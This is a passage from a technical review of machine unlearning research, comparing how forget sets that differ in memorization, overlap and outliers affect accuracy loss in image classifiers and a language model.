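In most of the experiments so far, retraining without the forget set barely lowered accuracy, so lost information could explain little of the damage. It could explain more when the forget set contains highly memorized examples, because a model usually can't predict their labels from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang measured how much such examples contribute to accuracy by deleting them and retraining. About 32 percent of the images in ImageNet had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of random images were removed.

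The small gap between these figures probably understates how useful some of the memorized images are, because a random third of the data contains about a third of the memorized images. The memorized group also includes mislabeled images, whose removal should improve accuracy.

In a second experiment, on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first made a correct prediction on the second at least 15 percentage points more likely. They found 1,015 pairs, which contain at most 1,015 training images, or 2 percent of the training set. Retraining without these images lowered accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent, averaged over 100 runs. Models trained on a random 70 percent of the data, which left out 15,000 images, reached 72.3 percent. Per image, removing the selected images lowered accuracy at least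 ten times as much as removing random ones.

The loss would probably be smaller on new test images, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on this test set. The 888 test images in the pairs account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, and accuracy on them fell from 72 to 45 percent. Some pairs are also near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, although most of the weaker pairs show similar but separate scenes.

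### Why a single example can matter

Feldman and Zhang wanted to test an explanation called the long-tail theory. A class often consists of a few common kinds of image and many rare ones. For instance, most pictures of bees might show them on flowers, and only one might show a bee in a jar. A model that doesn't learn from that picture will probably misclassify other bees in jars. But during training, the picture looks much like a labeling error, since both are unlike the rest of their class, so the model has to memorize both to reach the highest accuracy.

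The pairs fit this account. Of the 888 affected CIFAR-100 test images, 774 depended strongly on just one training image, as did 1,298 of the 1,462 on ImageNet. MNIST, where images vary much less, had only 35 pairs.

The theory also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model can lose when examples are deleted. If a kind of image appears once among n training examples, it probably makes up about 1/n of all images. Suppose the model classifies that kind correctly with the example and always fails without it. Deleting k such examples then lowers test accuracy by about k/n. For 1,015 images out of 50,000, the estimated drop is 2.0 percentage points, close to the measured 2.5.

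The estimate is 0.2 points for 100 condensed images and 0.06 for 25 handwritten digits. The approximate methods lost between 20 and 88 points in those cases. Rare examples hold information that nothing else in the data supplies, but a small number of them can't hold enough to explain losses that large. The unavoidable loss can still be severe for the rare kinds, as the fall from 72 to 45 percent shows.

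### Forget sets at three levels of memorization

Zhao and colleagues ran approximate unlearning on both kinds of example. They ranked the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (45,000 in each) by memorization score and made three forget sets from each dataset: the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 closest to 0.5, and the 3,000 with the highest. They rated the results with the combined score described earlier, which they call the tug-of-war score. A perfect match with the retrained model scores 1.

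On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent scored 0.94 when unlearning typical images (those with the lowest memorization scores) and 0.33 when unlearning highly memorized ones. The influence update's score fell from 0.99 to 0.38. Most of each drop reflects a failure to forget. After gradient ascent, the model still classified 85 percent of the memorized images correctly, compared with 23 percent for the retrained model. Leaving the original model unchanged does no damage, yet it scores 0.99 for typical images and 0.23 for memorized ones.

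Zhao's team also list the separate accuracies, from which the overshoot on test images follows. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, typical | CIFAR-10, memorized | CIFAR-100, typical | CIFAR-100, memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.9 | 8.1 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Ascent plus training on the retain set | 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
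| Influence update | 1.1 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 2.4 |
| Further training on the retain set | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| The same, pushing weights toward zero | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| SalUn | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Random labels | 9.9 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 17.2 |

The first row, with its sign reversed, also measures lost information. Retraining without the memorized images lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points on each dataset. By the k/n estimate, the drop could have reached 6.7 points if every deleted image were the only one of its kind, so many of them probably weren't, or had wrong labels. But the original models' accuracies have 95 percent intervals of about ±3 points, so even the 1.4-point drop is uncertain.

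On CIFAR-10, memorized images caused more overshoot than typical ones with both kinds of ascent and with the influence update. These three methods follow the forget set's own gradients, and the medium set fell in between with all of them. The large-update explanation predicts this, since a memorized image is likely to have a larger residual and a longer gradient. Methods that use false labels or only the retain set did less damage with memorized images. However, Zhao's team don't report gradient lengths, and the difference is larger than the statistical uncertainty only for the influence update.

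The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-100, where every method did more damage with memorized images. Even further training on the retain set, which never uses the forgotten images, lowered accuracy by 10.2 points with memorized images, compared with 2.4 with typical ones. Some of the extra damage may come from harsher settings and not directly from the images. Zhao's team chose the settings that gave the best tug-of-war score for each method and forget set. With typical images there is almost nothing to forget, so gentle settings score best. The retrained model classified only 2.6 percent of the memorized images correctly, and settings that come close to this can score well even if they reduce test accuracy.

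None of these results is nearly as severe as the collapse with condensed images or hard digits. The forget sets here were much larger, but Zhao's team tuned each method separately, whereas Ma and colleagues tuned theirs only on ordinary images.

### Are the hardest images to erase also the most harmful?

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, used an optimization algorithm to find the forget set that is hardest to erase. Let w_i be 1 if training image i belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let θ_u(w) be the weights after unlearning that set. The algorithm looks for a set of fixed size that minimizes

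$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i,\theta_u(w))$$

apart from a small penalty on w. It alternates between unlearning a candidate set and shifting the selection toward images on which the unlearned model still has a low loss.

The result is almost the reverse of the one for Zhao's highly memorized set. Models retrained without these images still classified practically all of them correctly, whether the set was 1 percent or 20 percent of CIFAR-10. Models retrained without random forget sets misclassified between 5 and 6 percent of the removed images. "Hard to erase" here means that the model keeps classifying the images correctly. By the field's usual standard, which is comparison with the retrained model, they are easy to erase because the retrained model also classifies them correctly.

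Deleting the hardest images also did not lower test accuracy. A ResNet-18 retrained without the hardest 10 percent reached 94.66 percent, compared with 94.38 percent after random deletions. Fan's team found that training on the remaining images works about as well as training on subsets chosen by specialized selection methods. In a collection of celebrity portraits where most blond people are women, the hardest set contained many blond women, a group the model could easily learn from the other pictures.

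Approximate unlearning of the hardest 10 percent usually wasn't much more harmful than unlearning random images either. For six of the nine methods Fan's team tested, overshoot on test images was within one point of its value for random images. SCRUB did better than with random images, where its results varied widely between runs. The other two methods did far worse, with overshoot rising from 2.6 points to 19.3 for boundary expanding and from 6.9 to 22.6 for boundary shrinking.

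Both methods make the network assign the forgotten images to a different class. A network trained to stop labeling a typical cat as a cat will probably also mislabel similar cats in the retain set. Accuracy on the retain set did fall, to 81 and 78 percent. Random labels and SalUn also change labels but lost less than one point of test accuracy, perhaps because they normally keep training on correctly labeled images from the retain set. Typical images are therefore harmless to unlearn only with some methods, and their resemblance to the retained images may matter more than how informative they are.

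### Moving to flatter regions of the loss

The optimizer also matters. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) repeated the comparison with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for nearby weights where the loss is especially high, then takes a step that lowers the loss there. Training this way tends to end in regions of low curvature, where a given change to the weights should do less harm. The forget sets contained about 5 percent of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

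Tang and Khanna changed the tug-of-war score to use signed instead of absolute differences in accuracy, so a model scores higher if it is more accurate than the retrained one on test images or less accurate on the forget set. With an ordinary optimizer, ascent combined with training on the retain set scored 0.89 on typical ImageNet images and 0.79 on memorized ones. SalUn scored 0.95 on typical images and 0.45 on memorized ones. Zhao's team had found the opposite for SalUn on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.77 on typical images and 0.89 on memorized ones, but on CIFAR-100 their scores were also higher for typical images.

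One of the lowest scores, 0.13, came from using SCRUB on typical CIFAR-100 images; it scored 0.58 on memorized ones. The retrained model gets nearly all typical images right, so the forget set can hardly lower the signed score, and the low score must have come from the retain and test images. When SCRUB used a version of sharpness-aware minimization instead, with matching settings, it scored 0.98 on the same forget set, so the damage depended heavily on the optimizer.

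Sharpness-aware unlearning generally kept accuracy higher on the retain and test sets, but the ordinary optimizer often forgot more. Tang and Khanna therefore divided the weights into two groups by the size of their gradients on the forget set. Their method, Sharp MinMax, moves the weights that serve the retain set toward a flat region and those used in forgetting toward a sharp one. This raised the score on memorized ImageNet images from 0.79 to 0.87 but lowered it on typical ones from 0.92 to 0.90.

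### Different treatment for different examples

Since the best method varies with the forget set, Zhao and colleagues also tried splitting a mixed set by memorization score. The set combined 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of the three levels. They left the typical images alone, trained the model further to forget the medium ones, then ran SalUn on the most memorized. This gave a tug-of-war score of 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best of the four methods they applied to the whole set at once. Grouping the images by memorization mattered, because splitting the set into three random parts lowered the score for all four methods. The order in which they unlearned the groups made little difference.

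Memorization scores take thousands of training runs to compute, but the model's average confidence in an image's correct label during training is a substitute that takes much less compute. Its rank correlation with the memorization score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100.

*IMU* (2025) instead uses a single method and varies its strength. It estimates how much each example contributes to the model's memory of the forget set and gives influential examples a larger share of the update. This should focus the update on what the model has memorized. It could also do more damage to the model's accuracy if those examples have the largest gradients, as the experiments with hard images suggest they might.

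*IMU* saves much computation by estimating influence at the final classifier layer. Feldman and Zhang had poor results with a related shortcut, retraining only the last layer on fixed features. This gave 38 CIFAR-100 images memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorization evidently happens in earlier layers, although *IMU* uses a different estimator and may not share the problem.

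*RapidUn* (2025) applies influence weighting to language models and includes each forget example's influence on the retained ones. This is more directly relevant to lost accuracy, because an example can be important to the forget set without affecting anything else.

### Does skipping an example satisfy a deletion request?

Kleiman and colleagues go further and leave the least influential examples out of unlearning. They estimate the influence of every training example, drop the lowest-ranked ones from both the forget set and the retain set, and run an existing unlearning algorithm on the rest. This cut running time by up to about 50 percent with little change in accuracy. Most of the saving came from the shorter retain set. In a test that removed whole CIFAR-10 classes, shortening only the forget set reduced the average time from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds, and test accuracy went from 75.4 to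 76.0 percent.

The slowest method of estimating influence took about seven hours for CIFAR-10 on one H100, a powerful AI chip. If it saved 20 seconds per request, it would take about 1,260 requests to make up that time. Recording which examples have small gradients during the original training takes almost no extra compute, but the company has to plan for it in advance.

If the goal is a model that behaves like the retrained one, unlearning can skip an example with no influence, because retraining without it would change nothing. Zhao's results support this for typical images, where the unchanged CIFAR-10 model scored as high as any unlearning method. Kleiman's team also tested whether an attacker could tell the forgotten examples from test examples. The attacks they list for CIFAR-10 images were right about half the time, roughly as often as guessing, whether or not the team had skipped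 the low-influence examples.

But examples that don't matter individually can matter together. Suppose a user asks a company to delete 50 nearly identical portraits. Removing any one has almost no effect because the other 49 remain, so all 50 may get low influence scores. If the company skips unlearning them, the model can still recognize the user's face. Kleiman's team saw a similar limit when they retrained a model without the least influential CIFAR-10 images. The new model could still classify the removed images when there were about 2,000 of them, whichever method was used to estimate influence. With the best method, they could remove about 5,000 before accuracy on those images dropped.

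They also prove that the error in the estimated influence of a whole forget set grows only with the square of the set's share of the data. The proof requires a strictly convex loss, so it doesn't cover deep networks. The attack results are averages, which could hide a few people whose data remains exposed.

Besides changing the model's behavior, a company that receives a deletion request has to erase the stored file and keep it out of later training, including any repair training on the retain set. Accuracy tests and simulated attacks can't settle whether the law would accept a model that trained on someone's data but behaves as if it hadn't.

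## Forget sets that resemble the data being kept

Unlearning an image can also damage the network's predictions for similar images in the retain set. The overlap explanation is that similar images depend on the same weights in the same way, so raising the loss on the forgotten image also raises it on the retained ones. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (September 2025), with experiments on CIFAR-10 and proofs for much simpler models.

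### A comparison with 100 retrained models

The networks were ResNet-9s, smaller relatives of ResNet-18. The team used plain gradient ascent and a combined method that, in each epoch, follows the ascent steps with ordinary training on the retain set. They tried 35 combinations of settings for gradient ascent and 48 for the combined method, applied each combination to 100 networks, and reported all the results instead of only the best.

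For every image, they measured the margin, which is how strongly a network favors the correct label over the others, in the 100 unlearned networks and in 100 retrained ones. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of margins. It is zero if they have the same distribution, and 4.5 if they form two equally wide bell curves whose centers are three standard deviations apart. The team reported the 95th percentile, so a method has to match the retrained networks on nearly every image to do well. The original network, before any unlearning, does well on fresh images but badly on the forget set, while a badly damaged network does badly on both.

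The score and the nine forget sets come from *Attribute-to-Delete* by Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024). Three of the sets are random, with 10, 100 and 500 images. The other six come from a table of how much each of the 50,000 training images influences the predictions on every other image. Principal component analysis finds the strongest patterns, or components, in this table. Images that score high on the same component tend to influence the same predictions, and each of the six sets contains the images with the most extreme scores on the first or second component.

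No run of either method showed any sign of unlearning the highly important images, which came from the first component. With random images, some ascent runs came closer to the retrained networks on the forget set but significantly damaged performance on other data. Some runs of the combined method unlearned images from the second component without breaking the network. Those runs needed about 25 percent of the compute of full retraining to unlearn 0.2 percent of the data.

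The choice of images matters, but the experiment doesn't show that overlap is the reason. The team didn't measure how much each forget set overlaps with its retain set, and a random sample should resemble the rest of the data at least as closely as any selected one. The support for the overlap explanation is mainly theoretical.

### How far accuracy should fall

For a network retrained without them, randomly chosen images are simply new images. Its accuracy on them, Acc_F, should therefore be close to its accuracy on test images, Acc_T. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make this precise with a standard inequality:

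$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{Acc}_T-\text{Acc}_F|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2|F|\varepsilon^2}$$

With 500 forgotten images, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points or more is below 0.01 percent. With 100 images, the chance is at most 27 percent. With ten, the upper bound exceeds 100 percent, so it gives no information.

The original network classifies almost all its training images correctly, so correct unlearning lowers accuracy on a random forget set from nearly 100 percent to the test level and no further. A method that lowers it further produces a network that differs from the retrained one. The team concludes that this harms the network's general performance, but the difference alone doesn't establish that. A network could in principle get those 500 images wrong and everything else right, just as it can memorize 500 wrong labels. Test accuracy falls only if the method can't single out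 the forgotten images, and the overlap explanation has to account for that failure.

When the forget set closely resembles the retained data, there can also be almost nothing to forget. MNIST has so many near-duplicates that the team found it hard to tell the original network from one retrained without 10 percent of the data. An unlearning method can therefore seem to succeed on such a dataset even if it barely changes the network.

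### When ascent and retraining go in opposite directions

The main proofs concern logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights and, for convenience, an exponential loss. In the simplest version, each feature occurs in its own separate group of examples, and a larger weight w on a feature makes the predictions for its whole group more confident. Let p be the share of the retain set that has a certain feature, q its share of the forget set, and s its share of all the training data, which lies between p and q. The team's equations for the final weight then reduce to

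$$\lambda w=s\,e^{-w}\ \text{(original)},\qquad \lambda w=p\,e^{-w}\ \text{(retrained)},\qquad \lambda w=(p-q)\,e^{-w}\ \text{(combined method)}$$

The left side is the penalty's pull toward zero, and the right side is the data's pull toward a larger weight.

The penalty changes the balance of gradients in the same way as weight decay in the worked calculation. Reducing the loss on either the forget set or the retain set would increase the weight, and only the penalty counteracts this. Gradient ascent on the forget set therefore lowers the weight, which increases the loss on the retain set from the first step.

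Suppose 90 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 forgotten ones have the feature, and λ is 0.01. The original weight is 1.71. Retraining raises it to 1.75, because the feature is slightly more common once the forget set is gone. The combined method lowers it to 1.33. Early stopping can't help, since every step goes the wrong way, and it would be better to leave the model alone. (The method averages the loss over each set separately, so the 100 forgotten examples count as much as the 900 retained ones. If ascent had less than a tenth of that strength, the weight would move up, toward the retrained value.)

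If the feature is equally common in both sets, retraining doesn't change its weight, but the combined method drives it to zero. A weaker penalty makes this worse because the original weight is larger. With p = q = 0.1, the method removes a weight of 1.75 when λ is 0.01 and 5.25 when λ is 0.0001.

The result is different when the feature is more common in the forget set. If there are only ten forgotten examples and all of them have the feature, retraining lowers its weight from 1.81 to 1.75. The combined method also lowers the weight, but continues past 1.75 without limit. Ascent therefore starts in the right direction, and the only problem is when to stop. Requests to forget a group of similar examples may often resemble this case, so the finding that ascent does harm however early it stops may not apply to them.

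Mavrothalassitis and colleagues extend the analysis to forgotten and retained examples whose features partly overlap. They find numerically that ascent still moves away from the retrained model in a wide range of cases. They acknowledge that their models are simple and that the proofs don't rule out better behavior in complex ones.

### Fourteen points at four locations

Another example tests whether further training on the retain set can repair the damage. Fourteen points lie at four positions on a line, and the model has to separate the positive points from the negative ones. It then has to forget two of the four points at position 4.

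| Position | Label | Original data | Retain set | Left after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Most the model can get right | | 13 | 11 | 10 |

The model's prediction depends on the sign of 1 + ax + bx², where a and b are its two weights. This curve changes sign at most twice, but the labels change three times along the line, so the model must get one position wrong. On the original data, it does best by misclassifying the single point at position 3, which leaves 13 of 14 points correct. This is also best after retraining, with 11 of 12 correct.

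In the combined method, the two forgotten points at position 4 have an equal and opposite effect on the weights to the two retained points there, so the four points cancel out. The model can then fit all ten of the other retained points by treating position 4 as negative. But this gets the two retained points at position 4 wrong, so the model correctly classifies only 10 of the 12 points in the retain set.

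Further training doesn't necessarily undo this. The new solution is a local minimum of the loss on the retain set, so small training steps can't leave it, even though a solution with lower loss exists. Retraining would have reduced accuracy only on the two deleted points, so the additional error comes from unlearning going too far.

The forgotten points in this example are exact copies of retained ones, and the cancellation is exact only if each forgotten point has the same weight as each retained one. A weaker ascent term would avoid the problem here, but the team points out that a similar counterexample exists for any fixed ratio of the weights.

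### No one knows where to stop

Gradient ascent should raise the loss on each forgotten example to its value in the retrained model, but nobody knows that value without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Overlap between the forget and retain sets makes the targets harder to guess. If many similar examples remain, the loss on a forgotten example should barely rise. But the loss on some retained examples should rise, because the forget set contained similar examples that helped the model classify them. A method that raises the loss on the whole forget set and holds it steady on the whole retain set therefore won't match the retrained model.

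Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show how easily this can mislead researchers. Some of their ascent runs seemed to work when there were only ten random images to forget, but they had to compare their runs with retrained networks to find these. Without those networks, a researcher would have to guess both the learning rate and the stopping point.

No single stopping point suits every example, either. Georgiev's team tracked individual images through a run of SCRUB and found that the networks came close to the retrained ones at different times for different images, then moved away again on many of them.

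Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, saw the same thing in Google's PaLM 2 language model. They trained it to memorize 100 strings of random characters and then made it unlearn them. After two epochs, an attacker who knew how models behave when trained with and without each string could no longer reliably tell that the model had trained on them. By the tenth epoch, the attack worked as well as before unlearning, because the model now assigned the strings suspiciously low probabilities. The model took longer to forget private facts and false statements in ordinary English.

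Hayes and colleagues then gave each string its own stopping point. They trained models without the strings to find the probability each string should have after unlearning, and stopped updating on a string once its probability fell to that target. Many strings kept losing probability anyway, and at the end of the run the attack was still right more than 75 percent of the time. The team suspects that the model was learning to assign low probability to *any* random string. If so, the individual stopping points failed, even with known targets, because the strings were similar enough that unlearning some also lowered the probability of others.

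Training the network to reproduce the targets works much better. Georgiev and colleagues trained a network to match a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and on a small sample of the retain set, minimizing the squared difference. This doesn't push the loss up indefinitely, because each example's gradient vanishes at its target. If unlearning one example moves another past its target, the next step moves it back. The network came close to the retrained ones with less than 5 percent of the compute that retraining takes, and longer training rarely made the result worse for an individual image.

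Mavrothalassitis's team took its forget sets from the same work, so the forgotten and retained images were just as similar as before. That similarity did little harm once the updates had a target to move toward. Overlap therefore seems to be dangerous mainly when the unlearning method gives its updates no such target.

The method above needs a retrained model, so Georgiev's team predicted that model's outputs instead. They estimated how much each forgotten example contributes to each output and subtracted those contributions. This worked nearly as well and didn't reduce accuracy on retained or new images. The estimates took thousands of training runs, up to 40,000 in one comparison, although a company could reuse them for later unlearning requests. Faster estimates gave worse results.

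### Measuring overlap inside the network

Zhao and colleagues tested overlap directly by measuring it in the features that enter the network's last layer. Their entanglement score is

$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\phi_i-\mu_R\|^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\|\phi_j-\mu_F\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

where φ_i stands for the features of image i, μ_R and μ_F are the averages for the retain set and the forget set, and μ is the average for all the training data. The top measures how widely each set scatters and the bottom how far apart the two averages are. Two broad clouds around nearly the same center get a high score.

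To make forget sets with different scores, the team ranked the CIFAR-10 images by distance from μ. The 3,000 most distant images became the low-entanglement set, and two groups closer to μ became the medium and high sets. The overshoot rows in the table come from the team's reported test accuracies.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement score | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| Mean memorization score | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
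| Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.3% |
| Tug-of-war score, no unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Tug-of-war score, gradient ascent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Overshoot, gradient ascent | 2.3 points | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Overshoot, ascent plus training on the retain set | 1.3 points | 5.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Overshoot, influence update | 2.4 points | 4.9 points | 6.6 points |
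| Overshoot, SalUn | 8.2 points | 7.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Overshoot, random labels | 6.6 points | 10.0 points | 11.4 points |

Zhao's team concludes that unlearning gets harder as entanglement rises, because every method had a lower tug-of-war score on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement one. But the score fell just as much for the unchanged network as for gradient ascent. The high-entanglement set requires more forgetting, because the retrained model gets only 77 percent of it right.

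The drop in test accuracy follows entanglement much less closely. It grew steadily with entanglement under the influence update and random labels, but under both kinds of ascent it was largest for the medium-entanglement set, and under SalUn it was smallest for the high-entanglement set. Many of the accuracies have 95 percent intervals of several points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

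The two methods that use wrong labels, SalUn and random labels, had the lowest tug-of-war scores on the high set. Zhao's team suggests this is because a false label for one image also affects its neighbors in the retain set. With random labels, accuracy on the retain set did fall, from 95.4 percent for the low set to 91.9 percent for the high set, but with SalUn it rose from 91.4 to almost 100 percent. SalUn scored low on the high set because it forgot too much, and the network classified only 41 percent of that set correctly.

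The table shows that the three sets also differ in memorization. The high set contains more memorized images, possibly because an image close to the average of all ten classes may not clearly belong to any of them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of overlap from the effect of difficulty.

The forget sets that Zhao's team had sorted by memorization provide a better test of the overlap explanation. On CIFAR-10, the score was 21,134 for the typical images and 14,737 for the highly memorized ones. If overlap alone determined the damage, unlearning the typical images should have done more damage. With gradient ascent and the influence update, it did less, as the previous section showed.

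### The least that forgetting can cost

The score compares positions in feature space, but unlearning works through gradients. Chen and colleagues, in *How Hard Can It Be?* (June 2026), ask how little a single step can harm the retain set if it must raise the loss on the forget set by at least Q. With g_R and g_F for the average gradients of the two sets and B for the maximum length of the step d, the problem is

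$$\text{minimize } g_R\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_F\cdot d\ge Q,\quad \|d\|\le B$$

The answer depends on two numbers. One is the cosine a of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite. The other is c = Q/(B‖g_F‖), the required forgetting as a fraction of the most that one step could achieve. If a is at most −c, ordinary training on the retain set also produces enough forgetting. Otherwise the smallest possible change in the retain loss is

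$$B\,\|g_R\|\left(c\,a-\sqrt{(1-c^2)(1-a^2)}\right)$$

The least possible harm to the retain set grows with a, the cosine between the forget and retain gradients. Some harm is unavoidable once a exceeds √(1 − c²), where c is the fraction of the possible forgetting that the step must achieve. That threshold is 0.87 for 50 percent of the possible forgetting and 0.44 for 90 percent. Plain ascent does worse because it doesn't use any of the step to offset the harm, so to first order it harms the retain set whenever the cosine is positive.

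Chen's team measures hardness by the dot product of the two gradients and proves that the minimum damage to the model never falls as the dot product rises, if the gradients' lengths stay fixed. When the lengths differ between examples, the order can reverse. A longer forget-set gradient makes c smaller, so the same rise in loss does less damage. By this measure, forgetting hard examples does little damage, but it does a lot in practice because people usually fix the learning rate and the number of steps, not the amount of forgetting.

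To test the measure, the team trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and started with one entire class as the forget set. They then replaced 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of it with random images from the rest of the data. The estimated dot product rose almost linearly with the share of random images, with correlations of 0.994 and 0.986 for two versions of their unlearning method. With more random images, it was also harder for other methods to raise the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. When the forget set was fully random, even the version designed to limit harm to performance on the retain set made the model perform worse on it.

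By this account, random images are the hardest to unlearn, yet in most experiments they did the least harm. The two results measure different things. Chen's team requires the forget loss to rise by a set amount, without checking whether it would rise that much in a retrained model. It would for a model retrained without an entire class, but a model retrained without random images still gets most of them right, so much of the forgetting required for them is a mistake. The experiment does show that forced forgetting hurts accuracy more when the forget set resembles the retained data.

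The dot product also grew during unlearning, which helps reconcile this result with the earlier calculation. In that calculation, the average gradients of the two sets point in opposite directions at an exact minimum, however similar the sets are. The gradients can align after ascent has moved the weights away from the minimum and the loss has begun to rise on both sets.

### Why typical examples usually do little harm

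Typical examples resemble the retain set more than any others do. If overlap alone determined the damage, unlearning them would hurt accuracy the most. But in all the comparisons with condensed, hard and high-risk images, unlearning typical examples hurt accuracy less. Overlap can explain the damage only if something else determines how much the overlap matters.

The most obvious explanation is the length of the update. Overlap affects which predictions change with the weights, but not how far the weights move. A network usually fits typical images so well that their gradients are tiny, so a fixed number of ascent steps may end before the weights have moved much. This limit disappears with methods that create large gradients even for well-fitted images. On CIFAR-10, random labels did more damage with typical images than with memorized ones, the reverse of the result for ascent. We would expect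 this if unlearning typical images could do a lot of damage but their small gradients normally prevented it.

To hurt accuracy much, the gradients of the forgotten images also have to add up, and in a random set they mostly cancel. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues suggest, as an intuition for their results, that images at the top of an influence component all push on directions to which the network's predictions are especially sensitive, while the effect of random images spreads over many weaker directions.

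Georgiev and colleagues found some support for this when they simplified their predictions of the retrained model's outputs by assuming that removing an example affects only the prediction for that example. This made no difference for a random forget set. For a non-random one, it made the predictions clearly worse, especially for the images that were already hardest to match, and rescaling didn't fix them. The effects of one example on another therefore matter much more when the forget set consists of related images. However, the test concerns the effects of retraining, not the damage from ascent.

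The harm also depends on how far the method changes the model beyond what retraining without the forget set would. For typical images the right change is close to zero, so a method that makes small changes can stop almost at once, while one that continues until forgetting is visible will overshoot.

None of these experiments varied overlap while holding gradient length constant, so it isn't clear how much overlap adds to the effect of a large update. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues suggest a measurement that could help. They would tabulate the influence of every forgotten example on every retained one and compute the table's spectral norm, which is large when many strong influences act together. They leave it to future work to test whether ascent does more damage as the norm rises.

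## Outliers in what a language model is told to forget

Forget sets also differ in how similar their examples are to one another. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found in *UPCORE* that a language model lost more of its other knowledge when its internal representations of the questions it had to forget were more spread out. Removing outliers from the forget set before unlearning prevented part of this loss. The model's confidence and the similarity of gradients, which matter in several of the explanations so far, had almost no correlation with the loss.

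Patil and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Most of their experiments drew on Counterfact, a collection of short factual prompts, such as one about the country where Kyoto University is located. They kept prompts whose answer is a single token (a word or part of one) and sorted them into seven topics. One topic was the retain set, and the other six were forget sets, which they unlearned in separate runs. They built six more forget sets in the same way from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

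### Measuring the spread

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, its hidden state. The team took the hidden state of each question's last token in the next-to-last layer. If h_i is that state for question i and h̄ is the average over the forget set F, the variance can be written as

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\|h_i-\bar h\|^2$$

The same quantity appears in the top half of Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score, as the scatter of the forget set.

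Across topics drawn from Wikipedia articles, this variance correlated at −0.714 with the model's utility after a fixed number of unlearning epochs. Utility here is the harmonic mean of the probabilities the model gives to correct answers it should keep.

### Pruning one question in ten

To find outliers, the team used an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features until every point stands alone. Outliers need few splits. The team dropped the 10 percent of questions that were easiest to isolate and made the model unlearn the rest with one of three methods, each of which also trained on the retain set:

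- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the correct answers.
- Refusal training teaches the model to reply with something like "I don't know".
- Negative preference optimization (NPO), the bounded loss of Zhang and colleagues, treats the correct answer as a rejected one and pushes against it less as it becomes unlikely.

The table shows results after ten epochs of gradient ascent, averaged over the six Counterfact topics. All figures except utility are ROUGE scores, which measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

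| | Original model | Full forget set | Random 90% | Outliers pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.997 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Retain set | 0.546 | 0.381 | 0.411 | 0.430 |
| Related questions outside the topic | 0.820 | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.190 |
| Real authors | 1.000 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| World facts | 0.872 | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.528 |
| Utility | 0.433 | 0.182 | 0.211 | 0.350 |

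Pruning the outliers avoided about two thirds of the utility loss, with almost the same amount of forgetting. The ROUGE scores improved much less, and on real authors the random subset did slightly better. Utility is a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on its lowest values, so making a few very unlikely answers more likely can raise it a lot. The model did badly on related questions in every case.

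The choice of the tenth epoch is also somewhat arbitrary, so Patil and colleagues plotted utility against forgetting over the whole run and measured the area under the curve. For gradient ascent, the area was 0.343 with the full set, 0.353 with the random subset and 0.387 with the pruned set. In the same order, the areas were 0.366, 0.332 and 0.381 for refusal training, and 0.199, 0.186 and 0.248 for NPO. Pruning helped with all three methods, but by less than the utility figures at the tenth epoch suggest.

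The model mostly forgot the pruned questions anyway. Their ROUGE score fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, 0.127 with refusal training and 0.231 with NPO. Because the answers were one token long, the NPO score means that the model still got about 23% of the pruned questions right. Scores for questions left out at random fell to similar levels. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that small random subsets can work about as well as full forget sets. Forgetting evidently spreads through a topic, which explains why the model forgot the pruned questions and probably also why its accuracy collapsed on related ones.

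### What the pruning experiment can show

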